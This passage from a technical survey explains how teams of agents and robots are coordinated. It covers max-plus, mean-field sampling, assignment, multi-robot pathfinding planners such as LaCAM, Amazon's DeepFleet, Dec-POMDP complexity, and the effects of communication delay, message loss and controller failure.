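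On a graph without loops, max-plus finds the best joint action once messages have crossed the whole graph, as long as there are no ties. On a graph with loops, information can return to the agent that sent it, which then counts it again. The message values may grow without limit, so implementations subtract a constant from each message, but even then the chosen actions may keep changing. A sensible controller therefore scores the joint action after every round and keeps the best one so far. For 20 agents with five actions each and all 190 possible links, a round takes 9,500 evaluations. Max-plus is therefore practical on dense graphs like this one, where elimination is infeasible, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best joint action.

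Deep coordination graphs, which date from 2020, combine max-plus with neural networks. A network takes what two linked agents have observed and outputs a table of payoffs for their pairs of actions. All links can share one network, so what the team learns about one pair carries over to the others. Max-plus picks the joint action, and Q-learning trains the networks on the team's reward. For two agents, one link can represent every payoff in the climbing game, including the penalties of −30. Because the method adds up payoffs over pairs, it can't exactly match the reward for a level-4 apple, which depends on four robots at once, but it can give the highest value to the joint action in which all four collect. With no links, each agent maximises its own value.

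### Interchangeable agents

Some teams have a link between every two agents and are still easy to control, because the agents are alike. If the reward depends only on how many agents choose each action, the controller can ignore who chooses what. Ten agents with five actions have 9,765,625 joint actions but only

$$\binom{10+5-1}{5-1} = \binom{14}{4} = 1{,}001$$

different profiles of counts. For 100 agents there are about 4.6 million profiles, against roughly $10^{70}$ joint actions.

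*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) gives an even simpler example, in which several traffic controllers each decide how many vehicles to send onto a main road. The reward depends only on the total, which should be neither too low nor too high. If ten controllers can each send zero to four vehicles, there are only 41 totals to compare.

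Usually the agents also have states, such as positions. The controller must then count how many agents are in each state and take each action. Researchers call this the mean-field approach, since each agent in effect faces the average of the others. With ten states and five actions there are 50 state-action pairs, and 100 agents can spread over them in about $10^{40}$ ways. The number of ways grows polynomially with the number of agents, but the exponent is the number of pairs, so in practice the approach helps only when the agents have very few states.

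### Sampling some of the agents

Anand and colleagues reduce the count further by looking at only $k$ of the $n$ agents. This works for the same reason opinion polls do. If half of a large population is in some state, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about five percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a million.

Their model has one global agent and $n$ local agents of the same kind. The reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of one term per local agent, and the algorithm has two stages:

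1. It learns Q-values for a small system with the global agent and only $k$ local agents, as if the others did not exist.
2. When the full team acts, the global agent draws $k$ local agents at random at every step and takes the action that the small system prescribes. Each local agent does the same with itself and $k-1$ randomly drawn others.

In the example with 50 pairs, sampling ten agents reduces the number of profiles from $10^{40}$ to about 63 billion. That is still a lot for a table, but the number no longer depends on the size of the team.

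The main theorem bounds how much the team loses compared with the best joint policy. With probability at least $1 - 1/(100e^k)$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{nk}\right)} + \frac{4}{\sqrt k},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $L$ is a term that grows only with the logarithm of $k$:

$$L = \ln\big(40\,r_{\max}\,|A_g|\,|A_l|\,|S_l|\big) + \big(|A_l|+\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\ln k + 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

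Here $S_l$ and $A_l$ are the sets of a local agent's states and actions, and $A_g$ is the set of the global agent's actions. Apart from $L$, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ in a large population, so halving it requires about four times as many sampled agents.

The constants in the bound are large. With 1,000 local agents that each have ten states and five actions, five global actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is about 42 for $k = 100$, although no policy can earn more than 10. In a very large population, $k$ would have to exceed 400,000 to bring the bound down to 1. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how fast the loss falls, but not for choosing how many agents a real controller should sample. Anand and colleagues report that in their experiments the policies improved steadily as $k$ grew, and that sampling was much faster than the full mean-field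 method.

The model also leaves out much of what makes coordination hard. A local agent's next state depends only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state, so two local robots cannot block each other. They also get no extra reward for lifting something together. The model does allow agents of different types, if the type is part of the state.

A follow-up, *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026), removes the assumption that local agents can observe one another. The global agent still sees $k$ of them, but each local agent sees only itself and the global agent. The algorithm alternates between improving the global policy and improving the local one, keeping the other fixed each time. It provably comes within about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of an equilibrium between the two policies. With less information,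 the guarantee weakens from nearly the best joint policy to something like an agent-by-agent optimum.

### Matching vehicles to riders

A taxi company with 20 free vehicles and 20 waiting riders can match them in $20!$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, ways. No two vehicles can take the same rider, so every vehicle affects every other, and a coordination graph for this problem would have all 190 links. The best match is still easy to find if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each matched pair. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of vehicles, and the cube of 20 is only 8,000.

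Suppose that three vehicles would need these numbers of minutes to reach three riders:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Rider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Vehicle B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Vehicle C | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Always taking the shortest remaining trip sends A to rider 1, C to rider 2 and B to rider 3, for a total of 17 minutes. The algorithm instead uses the fact that subtracting the same number from a whole row lowers the cost of every complete match equally, because each match uses exactly one entry of that row. The same goes for columns. Subtracting 2, 3 and 4 from the rows, and then 0, 1 and 3 from the columns, leaves

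| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Rider 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Vehicle B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Vehicle C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so a match that uses only zeros must be the best. Sending A to rider 2, B to rider 1 and C to rider 3 is such a match. Its total is 13 minutes, the sum of the numbers subtracted. In larger tables, the first round of subtractions often doesn't leave enough zeros for a full match, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there are enough.

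This solves a single time step. To account for later steps, a dispatcher can add to each entry an estimate of the vehicle's future value where the trip ends. The problem keeps its form as long as the total is a sum over vehicles. That no longer holds if, say, each vehicle has to pick up two riders and the cost depends on how well their routes fit together. Finding the best match is then NP-hard.

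### Paths for many robots

Warehouse robots that already have destinations still need routes that avoid collisions. This problem is called multi-agent pathfinding. In its standard version, robots move on a grid in discrete time steps, and each can move to one of up to four neighbouring squares or stay still. No two robots may occupy the same square at the same time or swap places in one step. A team of $n$ robots has up to $5^n$ joint moves, or about $10^{699}$ for 1,000 robots. Planners usually try to minimise the sum of the robots' arrival times. Yu and LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the best plan is NP-hard.

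Conflict-based search finds the best plan by resolving only the conflicts that arise. It first plans the shortest route for each robot as if the others weren't there. If two of these routes meet on some square at step 3, the search splits into two branches. One forbids the first robot from being on that square at step 3, and the other forbids the second. In each branch, only one robot needs a new route. Every collision-free plan satisfies at least one of these two conditions, so the split rules none of them out. The search always continues with the branch whose routes have the shortest total length, so the first plan it finds without conflicts is optimal. If the robots rarely meet, this takes little more than one route search per robot. But each conflict can double the number of branches, so 20 conflicts may produce a million.

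Chang and Harabor (2026) write in *Goal-Branching LaCAM* that conflict-based search does not scale to large, dense problems, and neither does a faster variant that returns a plan within a chosen factor of the best. Planners for such problems give up some plan quality.

One of them, PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking), plans a single time step by going through the robots in order of priority. Each robot takes the unclaimed square closest to its goal. If a robot that hasn't moved yet is standing there, that robot inherits the priority and must move first. If it can't, the first robot tries its next-best square. PIBT handles thousands of robots, but the robots can end up blocking each other permanently.

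*LaCAM* (Okumura, 2022) puts a search around PIBT. The search records placements, each listing every robot's position. From the current placement, it uses PIBT to generate just one next placement and continues from there. It goes back and adds a constraint, such as "robot 1 must go to square d", only if this leads to no new placement. In Okumura's example, two robots start at a and c, and the first step takes them to b and c. The next two attempts lead back to the same placement, and the third is impossible. Forcing robot 1 to d then leads to a new placement, and after one more step the robots are one move from their goals.

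LaCAM extends the constraints one robot at a time. If it exhausts them, it has tried every joint move from that placement, so it will find a plan if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. In the worst case it lists all the joint moves, but it usually needs very few. It solved every test with 400 robots on a 32-by-32 grid with 20% obstacles, in a median time of one second, and Okumura also ran it with up to 10,000 robots.

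These plans can be very wasteful. On one of six small puzzles, LaCAM's typical plan cost 1,752, while the best possible plan cost 121. LaCAM never needed more than about 0.2 seconds on any of the six, while an exact search took more than six minutes on another. A later version keeps searching after it finds a plan and would eventually reach the best one, but *Engineering LaCAM* (Okumura, 2023) calls its progress slow and impractical. Several improvements, such as spreading the routes out beforehand, cut the cost by about 30% for 409 robots on the same type of grid.

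### Current team sizes and plan quality

Planners now routinely find some plan for 1,000 robots on standard test maps. Arita and Okumura (2025), in *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, ran planners based on LaCAM on 644 problems with 200 to 1,000 robots, and the planners solved every problem within 30 seconds. Another planner, which starts with colliding routes and repairs them, failed on one map with 800 and 1,000 robots. Chang and Harabor tested four planners from the LaCAM family on all 33 maps of the usual benchmark, with up to 1,000 robots. All four solved every problem on 32 of the maps. One of them, LaCAM3, took about ten times as long as the basic version but found plans that were 19% better, so the basic version's first plans are still well short of the best.

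Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM*, tested a planner on up to 2,000 robots. The planner restarts many times within a 30-second limit. After each attempt, it penalizes moves that robots made often or that other robots blocked, so that the next attempt avoids the busiest passages. It produced more efficient plans than three other versions of LaCAM, especially with many robots. They also tested it on robots that move while the planner is still working. In that setting, the planner has between 0.5 and 10 seconds before it must commit to the next 5 to 20 moves, and it did better than a planner that improves the routes of a few robots at a time.

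Crowding is a bigger obstacle than the number of robots. Chang and Harabor filled 60% to 90% of the free squares on three 32-by-32 maps with narrow corridors. To clear a jam there, several robots may have to move away from their goals at the same time. PIBT rarely proposes this, because each robot prefers squares closer to its goal, and LaCAM then has to find the right combination by adding constraints one robot at a time. Chang and Harabor's remedy, Goal-Branching, gives a robot that is in the way a temporary goal somewhere else, often at random, and lets the search go back if that doesn't help. The table compares the first plans of the two methods:

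| Map | Solved by LaCAM | Solved by Goal-Branching | Speed-up | Cost compared with LaCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with narrower corridors | 30% | 86% | 13.8 times | +36% |
| Maze with wider corridors | 53% | 80% | 1.9 times | +26% |
| Small rooms | 50% | 100% | 10.6 times | +10% |

The last two columns cover only the problems that both methods solved. On the densest problems, which LaCAM almost never solves, Goal-Branching's plans typically have 60 to 360 times the cost of the direct routes the robots could take if they could pass through each other. A warehouse could hardly use such plans, but they show that a solution exists, and the planner can keep improving them.

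Real vehicles are also harder to plan for than robots on a grid because they cannot stop or turn instantly. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts LaCAM to warehouse vehicles by having PIBT plan several steps at once, including a path on which a lower-priority vehicle can come to a stop.

### DeepFleet

The largest fleet of this kind belongs to Amazon. In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites, and that a new AI model called DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. Each warehouse floor has its own fleet to coordinate, so a joint action covers far fewer than a million robots. Amazon mentions a couple of thousand in its technical explanation.

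DeepFleet is four neural networks that forecast the robots' movements instead of choosing them. Amazon knows the rules its robots follow and could in principle simulate the robots. But simulating a couple of thousand of them faster than real time would take too much computation, and planning already uses all the time available. A trained network needs much less computation to estimate where traffic will build up.

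Amazon Robotics (2025), in *DeepFleet*, compared the networks on seven days of data from seven floors that they had not seen in training. Each network predicted 60 seconds of movement:

| Network | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 10% |
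| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14% |

The robot-centric network predicts a robot's next action from information about that robot, its 30 nearest neighbours, and the closest objects and locations. It does this for all robots in parallel. A simple program then carries out the predicted actions one after another, and a robot waits if another has already reserved its path. The computation grows in proportion to the number of robots.

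Both networks that build on local interactions placed the robots more accurately than the two that give each robot a view of the whole floor, and they used far fewer parameters. We would expect this if a robot's movement depends mostly on a few others nearby, which is also when coordination graphs are useful. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the networks also differ in size and training data. The robot-centric network had seven times as much data as the robot-floor one.

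DeepFleet's contribution to control is less clear. Amazon writes that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, making the fleet 10% more efficient. But the same article describes predicting congestion as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. The technical paper measures only forecast accuracy, and neither of Amazon's announcements explains how the company arrived at the 10%.

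## When agents cannot pool what they see

The planners for warehouse robots have every robot's position at every step, but some other planners lack this information. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, describe two Mars rovers that receive their missions from a control centre on Earth and then cannot contact Earth or each other until the next transmission. Two rovers have few joint actions, and one planner can still choose both rovers' behaviour because it writes both missions. But it must choose that behaviour in advance, and each rover can respond only to what it sees itself.

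### From states to histories

A single agent that cannot see the full state faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid a, s')$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent needs its history $h$, the list of its past actions and observations. Its policy maps histories to actions.

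The agent can shorten this history to a belief $b$, which lists the probability of each state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

Once the agent has the belief, nothing else in the history helps to predict later states or rewards, so the agent can treat the belief as its state. This turns the POMDP into an MDP with infinitely many states.

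In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), each agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and its own observations $\Omega_i$. The transition and reward functions depend on the joint action, as in an MMDP, and all agents share the reward. The function $O(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. A central controller with pooled observations could use a policy $\mathbf{a} = \pi(h_1,\dots,h_n)$. In a Dec-POMDP, agent $i$ knows only its own history $h_i$, so its policy is $a_i = \pi_i(h_i)$.

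Each agent now needs more than a belief about the state to choose its actions well. Agent 1 also has to predict what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 has seen, and agent 2 has to predict agent 1 in the same way.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-step example. Two rescuers are looking for somebody trapped behind one of two doors, and left and right are equally likely. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and then chooses a door to enter. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door, and a negative amount $p$ if they split up.

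| Signals | Probability | Score with pooled signals | Score if each follows its own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.64 | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | −10 | −10 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0 on average | $p$ |

A controller that sees both signals averages 6. Rescuers who each follow their own signal average $6 + 0.32p$, where $p$ is the penalty for splitting up. With $p = -2$ they average 5.36. With $p = -20$ they average −0.4, and would do better to ignore their signals and agree on a door beforehand, which averages 0. The break-even point is $p = -18.75$. The signals are equally accurate throughout, so whether they are worth using depends on the penalty. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner that ignores its observations may therefore be behaving correctly.

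### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent has two actions, receives one of two observations after each action, and acts three times. It has one possible history before its first action (the empty one), two before its second and four before its third. A policy chooses an action for each of these seven histories, so there are $2^7 = 128$ policies. Two such agents have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ joint policies.

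| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

*A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives the number of deterministic joint policies over $H$ steps as $k^{\,n(m^H-1)/(m-1)}$ for $n$ agents that each have $k$ actions and $m$ observations. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories, which itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

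The number of policies alone doesn't explain why the problem is hard. A central controller that sees both agents' observations has four joint actions and $1+4+16 = 21$ joint histories over three steps. It therefore has $4^{21}$, or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, far more than the 16,384 available when the agents can't pool their observations. But the controller doesn't have to compare whole policies. It can find the best joint action for each of the 16 joint histories at the last step, then work backwards, which takes only $21 \times 4 = 84$ comparisons.

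When agents cannot pool what they see, a planner cannot choose the best joint action for each joint history separately. Agent 2 knows only its own history, so after a given history it takes the same action whatever agent 1 has seen. When the planner picks the best joint action for one joint history, it therefore also fixes agent 2's action in every other joint history where agent 2's own history is the same, and that action may be a bad choice there.

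### How hard the problem becomes

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved how much harder planning becomes when agents cannot pool what they see, a result they first presented in 2000. They asked whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least $K$ over a number of steps smaller than the number of states. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. They provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

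The same question is P-complete for an MDP, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle in which a player must cover an $n$-by-$n$ grid with tiles of a few types. Rules limit which types can go side by side and which can go one above the other, and the top-left square must have a particular type. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete if $n$ is written in binary, because a few digits can then specify a very large grid.

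Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, if they name tiles that don't fit for neighbouring squares, or if the top-left square gets the wrong tile. Since neither agent knows the other's square, each policy must assign a tile to every square, which makes it a complete tiling. The agents can avoid every loss only if a valid tiling exists. For a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, the environment needs 40 steps to reveal the two positions, and each policy covers more than a million squares.

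A central controller that sees both squares has an easier task. It only needs to choose two tiles that fit this pair of squares, and it can choose a different tile for the same square next time.

Bernstein and colleagues show that a three-agent problem can be NEXP-complete even if the agents' observations together always reveal the state. They add a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, so it doesn't help the other two.

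### Easier cases

The theorem describes the worst case, and some teams are easier to plan for. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-complete when the agents together observe the full state and no agent's actions affect what another agent observes or where that agent ends up.

The Mars rovers are of this kind. They work in different places, and only the reward connects them. For example, photographs of both sides of a rock are worth more than twice as much as a photograph of one side. Becker and colleagues developed an exact method for such pairs. Rover 2's policy affects which policy is best for rover 1 only through the probabilities of a few events, such as rover 2 photographing its side of the rock. The planner finds every policy for rover 1 that is best for some values of these probabilities, works out rover 2's best reply to each, and keeps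 the best pair.

Suppose a pair of photographs is worth 10 and a single photograph is worth nothing. Each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and keeps the rover from other work worth 2. If rover 2 succeeds with probability $y$, an attempt by rover 1 changes the total by $8y - 2$, so rover 1 should try if $y$ is above 0.25 and skip the rock otherwise. Rover 2 should do the same as rover 1, so the total is 0 if both skip the rock and $0.64 \times 10 - 4 = 2.4$ if both try. Improving one rover's policy at a time could leave both skipping the rock, since trying alone lowers the total by 2.

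### A coordinator that chooses rules

A central planner can handle the general case if it chooses rules instead of actions. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) divide what the agents know into common information, which all of them have, and private information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information and gives each agent a prescription, a function from that agent's private information to an action.

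Each rescuer receives one of two private signals and has two possible actions, so there are four possible prescriptions: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. The coordinator therefore chooses among $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of prescriptions, while a controller that saw both signals would choose among four joint actions.

Now suppose both rescuers also hear a neighbour shout "left" or "right", and the neighbour is right 60% of the time. After a shout of "left", telling both rescuers to go left earns 2 on average, and telling both to follow their signals earns $6 + 0.32p$, as before. The coordinator therefore prescribes following the signals if $p = -2$ and going left if $p = -20$.

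The shout also makes the search shorter. Without the coordinator, a rescuer's strategy must list an action for each of four combinations of shout and signal. Each rescuer has 16 such strategies, which makes 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two shouts separately, so it evaluates only $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs of prescriptions. Nayyar and colleagues report the same reduction in an example of this size.

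Nobody has to build the coordinator. Both rescuers heard the shout, so each can run its own copy.

The method extends to many steps if the agents share some of their observations and actions under a fixed protocol. The coordinator then keeps a belief over the state and everyone's private information, given the shared information. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with the same optimal value as the original. The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions, which is $|A_i|^{|P_i|}$ for an agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|P_i|$ possible values of its private information.

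This number depends strongly on how late the agents share what they see. Take two agents with two actions and two possible observations per step, where every observation reaches the other agent after a fixed delay:

| Delay in steps | Private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
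| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |

With no delay, the prescriptions are just actions, and the coordinator is the usual central controller. With a delay of four steps, the coordinator has 4.3 billion options at every step.

If the agents never share anything, the coordinator learns nothing during the mission and has to plan all of it beforehand. It tracks an occupancy state, which is the joint probability distribution over the state and all the agents' histories, rather than a belief about the state alone. For the rescuers, once they have their signals, this is a list of eight probabilities. For example, the probability that the victim is on the left and both signals are correct is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The list gets longer with every step because the number of possible histories multiplies. Planners can shorten it by merging similar histories or dropping old observations. According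 to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), planning still takes exponential time, and dropping old observations loses the best plan if those observations turn out to matter.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, speed up this advance planning by choosing a rule for one agent at a time, much as the Multi-Agent Transformer chooses actions. Each agent still acts on its own observations alone. Peralez and colleagues prove that, as with actions, choosing in order does not make the plan worse if the planner has the exact values of partial choices.

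The planner saves computation by building a rule one private history at a time, choosing the action for each history separately. It can do this because it stores the value of the future as a set of linear functions of the occupancy state, each of which stands for one way of continuing. Given one of these functions, the best action after a private history doesn't depend on what the same agent would do after its other histories. An agent with eight private histories and four actions has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ rules, but the planner compares only $8 \times 4 = 32$ values per linear function. In exchange, the planner takes $n$ times as many steps, and the occupancy state can still be exponentially large, so the method doesn't contradict the complexity theorem.

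Peralez and colleagues gave each method one hour on one processor core and reported the best of three runs. The table shows some of the total rewards. In the tiger problem, the agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and have to decide when to open a door.

| Problem | Agents | Steps | One rule at a time | All rules at once | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.2 | 1,895.2 | 560.2 |
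| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.2 | out of time | 124.7 |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 10 | 133.8 | 133.8 | 72.9 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | 185.5 | out of time | 91.1 |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.4 | out of time | −131.9 |

With two agents, the two planners tied in about half of the 28 tests, so the new method matters mainly for longer tasks and larger teams. With three to seven agents, choosing all rules at once ran out of time in 17 of 22 tests, while choosing one rule at a time always produced a plan.

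These plans need not be optimal. For five agents in the tiger problem, the planner's four-step plan earned 3.84 and its six-step plan earned −0.16. The difference of exactly 4 is apparently the penalty for listening for two more steps. Adding four listening steps to the four-step plan would then give −4.16 over eight steps, but the planner's eight-step plan earned only −5.43.

### What a message is worth

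Agents that can send messages while they work have less private information to plan around. Free, instant and correct messages restore the central problem, since agents that hear everything can do whatever they could have done with less information. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* works out what this does to the complexity:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
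|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even together, they may not know the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free messages help only in the two middle rows, where the agents have something to tell each other. A "P-complete" problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model. But the model lists every joint action, so its size still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

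If rescuer 1 announces its signal and both rescuers follow it, they average $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$, as much as a controller that sees both signals. This message raises their average reward by 0.64 if the penalty for splitting up is 2, and by 6 if the penalty is 20. If sending it reduces their reward by 1, they should send it only when the penalty is 20.

Over many steps, the agents also have to decide when to communicate. Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, consider two robots in opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid that want to meet as early as possible. Their moves sometimes fail, and each message carries a penalty. If they exchange positions at every step, they simulate a central controller, but most of the messages are redundant. Xuan and colleagues propose a rule that needs fewer messages, "no news is good news",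 under which the robots agree on a meeting place and send a message only when a failed move disrupts the plan. Suppose each move succeeds 90% of the time and the robots head for a third corner, three moves away from both. The probability that all six moves succeed, so that the robots arrive on time without sending a message, is $0.9^6$, or 53%.

*Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) uses a central controller to measure how much worse a team of robots run by AI models performs because its members have to talk to each other. The controller is a single model that receives every robot's camera image and private information and chooses all the actions. The measure is the controller's lead over the team. In the hospital tasks, this lead disappeared when a task was so easy that the team pooled its evidence without trouble, and when a task was too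 hard for the model even with all the information.

### Delay

A vehicle at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during a round trip of 100 milliseconds, so when a command from a remote controller arrives, it is based on a position 3 metres out of date. The controller can correct most of this error by extrapolating. Even if the vehicle has just begun to brake at 6 m/s², a forecast that assumes constant speed is wrong by only $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$ metres. But extrapolation cannot predict a new event, such as an obstacle coming into view. The vehicle then travels 3 metres before an order to brake can reach it, or 6 metres if the first message is lost and resending it takes another round trip.

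Zaher, Solovey and Cohen (2026), in *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems*, put the acceptable delay at tens to hundreds of milliseconds for vehicles that only keep each other informed, and at less than ten milliseconds for coordinated manoeuvres. They simulated a car that pulls out behind a truck to overtake and depends on radio messages to learn of an oncoming car in time to abort. With a standard protocol that resends lost messages, the warning arrived in time in about 60% of runs. Resending takes at least one round trip, and newer messages that have already arrived must wait for the missing one. A protocol that sends extra messages in advance, each combining several earlier ones, raised the figure to about 80%. The warning still came too late in about one run in five, so the car would need a way to protect itself without it.

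Limited bandwidth also causes delay. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) measured 5 to 20 megabits per second between robots in range of each other during a field mission on terrain like that of another planet. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is 7.4 megabits, so sending one takes 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. Robots on such a network can exchange positions or summaries at every step, but hardly everything their cameras record.

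### Lost messages

Suppose rescuer 1 announces its signal and follows it, but the message gets through only 70% of the time. If rescuer 2 hears nothing, it follows its own signal. When the penalty for splitting up is 20, they average $0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 4.08$, much better than the 0 they would get without messages. When the penalty is 100, they average −26 after a lost message and −3.6 overall, so they should ignore the channel and always take the same door.

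Recent tests with robots also show that the harm from lost or delayed messages depends on how much a plan relies on them. *EgoSwarm* (2026) tested robots that decide separately, with 30% of messages lost and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, their successes fell from 65 (72.2%) to 60 (66.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effect was much larger in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), where robots divide tasks by exchanging messages and can each claim several in advance. For one method, lost messages raised the total cost by 19.7% when robots claimed one task at a time and by 64.7% when they claimed twelve. Two of the three methods did best with twelve tasks when no messages were lost, but with two tasks when some were. The third still did best when robots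 claimed many tasks. The first two probably shifted because claiming more tasks in advance requires more agreements with other robots, and a lost message can spoil any of them.

A central controller can also allow for lost commands. In *Multi-robot Rigid Formation Navigation via Synchronous Motion and Discrete-time Communication-Control Optimization* (2025), a master robot steers the others by radio. It chooses commands that minimise the expected formation error, given the probability that each command arrives in time.

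### When the controller fails

A team that depends on one controller stops if the controller does, unless another machine can take over. *MATE-BT* (Lee, Gi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a handover with robots that rescue victims and put out fires. A lead robot assigns types of work, and the robots decide among themselves who takes which victim or fire. Every robot signals five times per second that it is still running. If the leader is silent for 2.5 seconds, the next robot in a fixed order takes over.

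Lee and colleagues ran two failure scenarios ten times each, and the robot team completed every run. The handover took about 2.45 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the time limit to pass. Missions averaged 324 seconds in one scenario and 367 in the other, compared with 253 without failures. The handover was too short to explain most of the extra time, but the team had also lost the work of the robots that failed.

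A shorter time limit would speed up the handover but cause false alarms. If each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost, two signs of life in a row go missing 9% of the time, while twelve in a row almost never do. A broken network can also split the team into two groups, each with its own leader. In Lee and colleagues' system, the robots agree on a single leader again once the groups regain contact.

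Robots can also carry a backup plan for when the central controller doesn't respond. In *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025), robots that share a charging station ask a central computer to approve each new route. If no answer comes by a deadline, each robot waits for a period set to keep two robots from needing the charger at once, then follows its last approved route.

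In some formations, the robots measure their positions relative to one leader, so losing it shifts every robot's frame of reference. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026) puts the typical shift at 0.57 metres for formations 1.92 metres across, even if the nearest surviving robot takes over. When the robots used the centre of the whole formation instead, losing one robot typically shifted the frame by 0.13 metres.

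A controller that keeps running can also stall the team by being wrong. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a run of a rival system in which, after a robot had put some soap in place, the central coordinator repeatedly judged the whole task to be nearly or fully complete and ordered the robots to wait. This is a single case, chosen to explain the rival's failures, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

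Central control has the advantage when part of the team fails but the controller survives. *Learning to crawl* (2025) simulated a crawler with 12 suckers, controlled either centrally or by each sucker separately. When one random sucker failed, the central versions lost less than 10% of their performance and the separate ones lost about 20%. When the sucker at the head failed, the fully separate version lost 60%, and a version with two control centres lost less than 20%.

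### When agents have to decide separately

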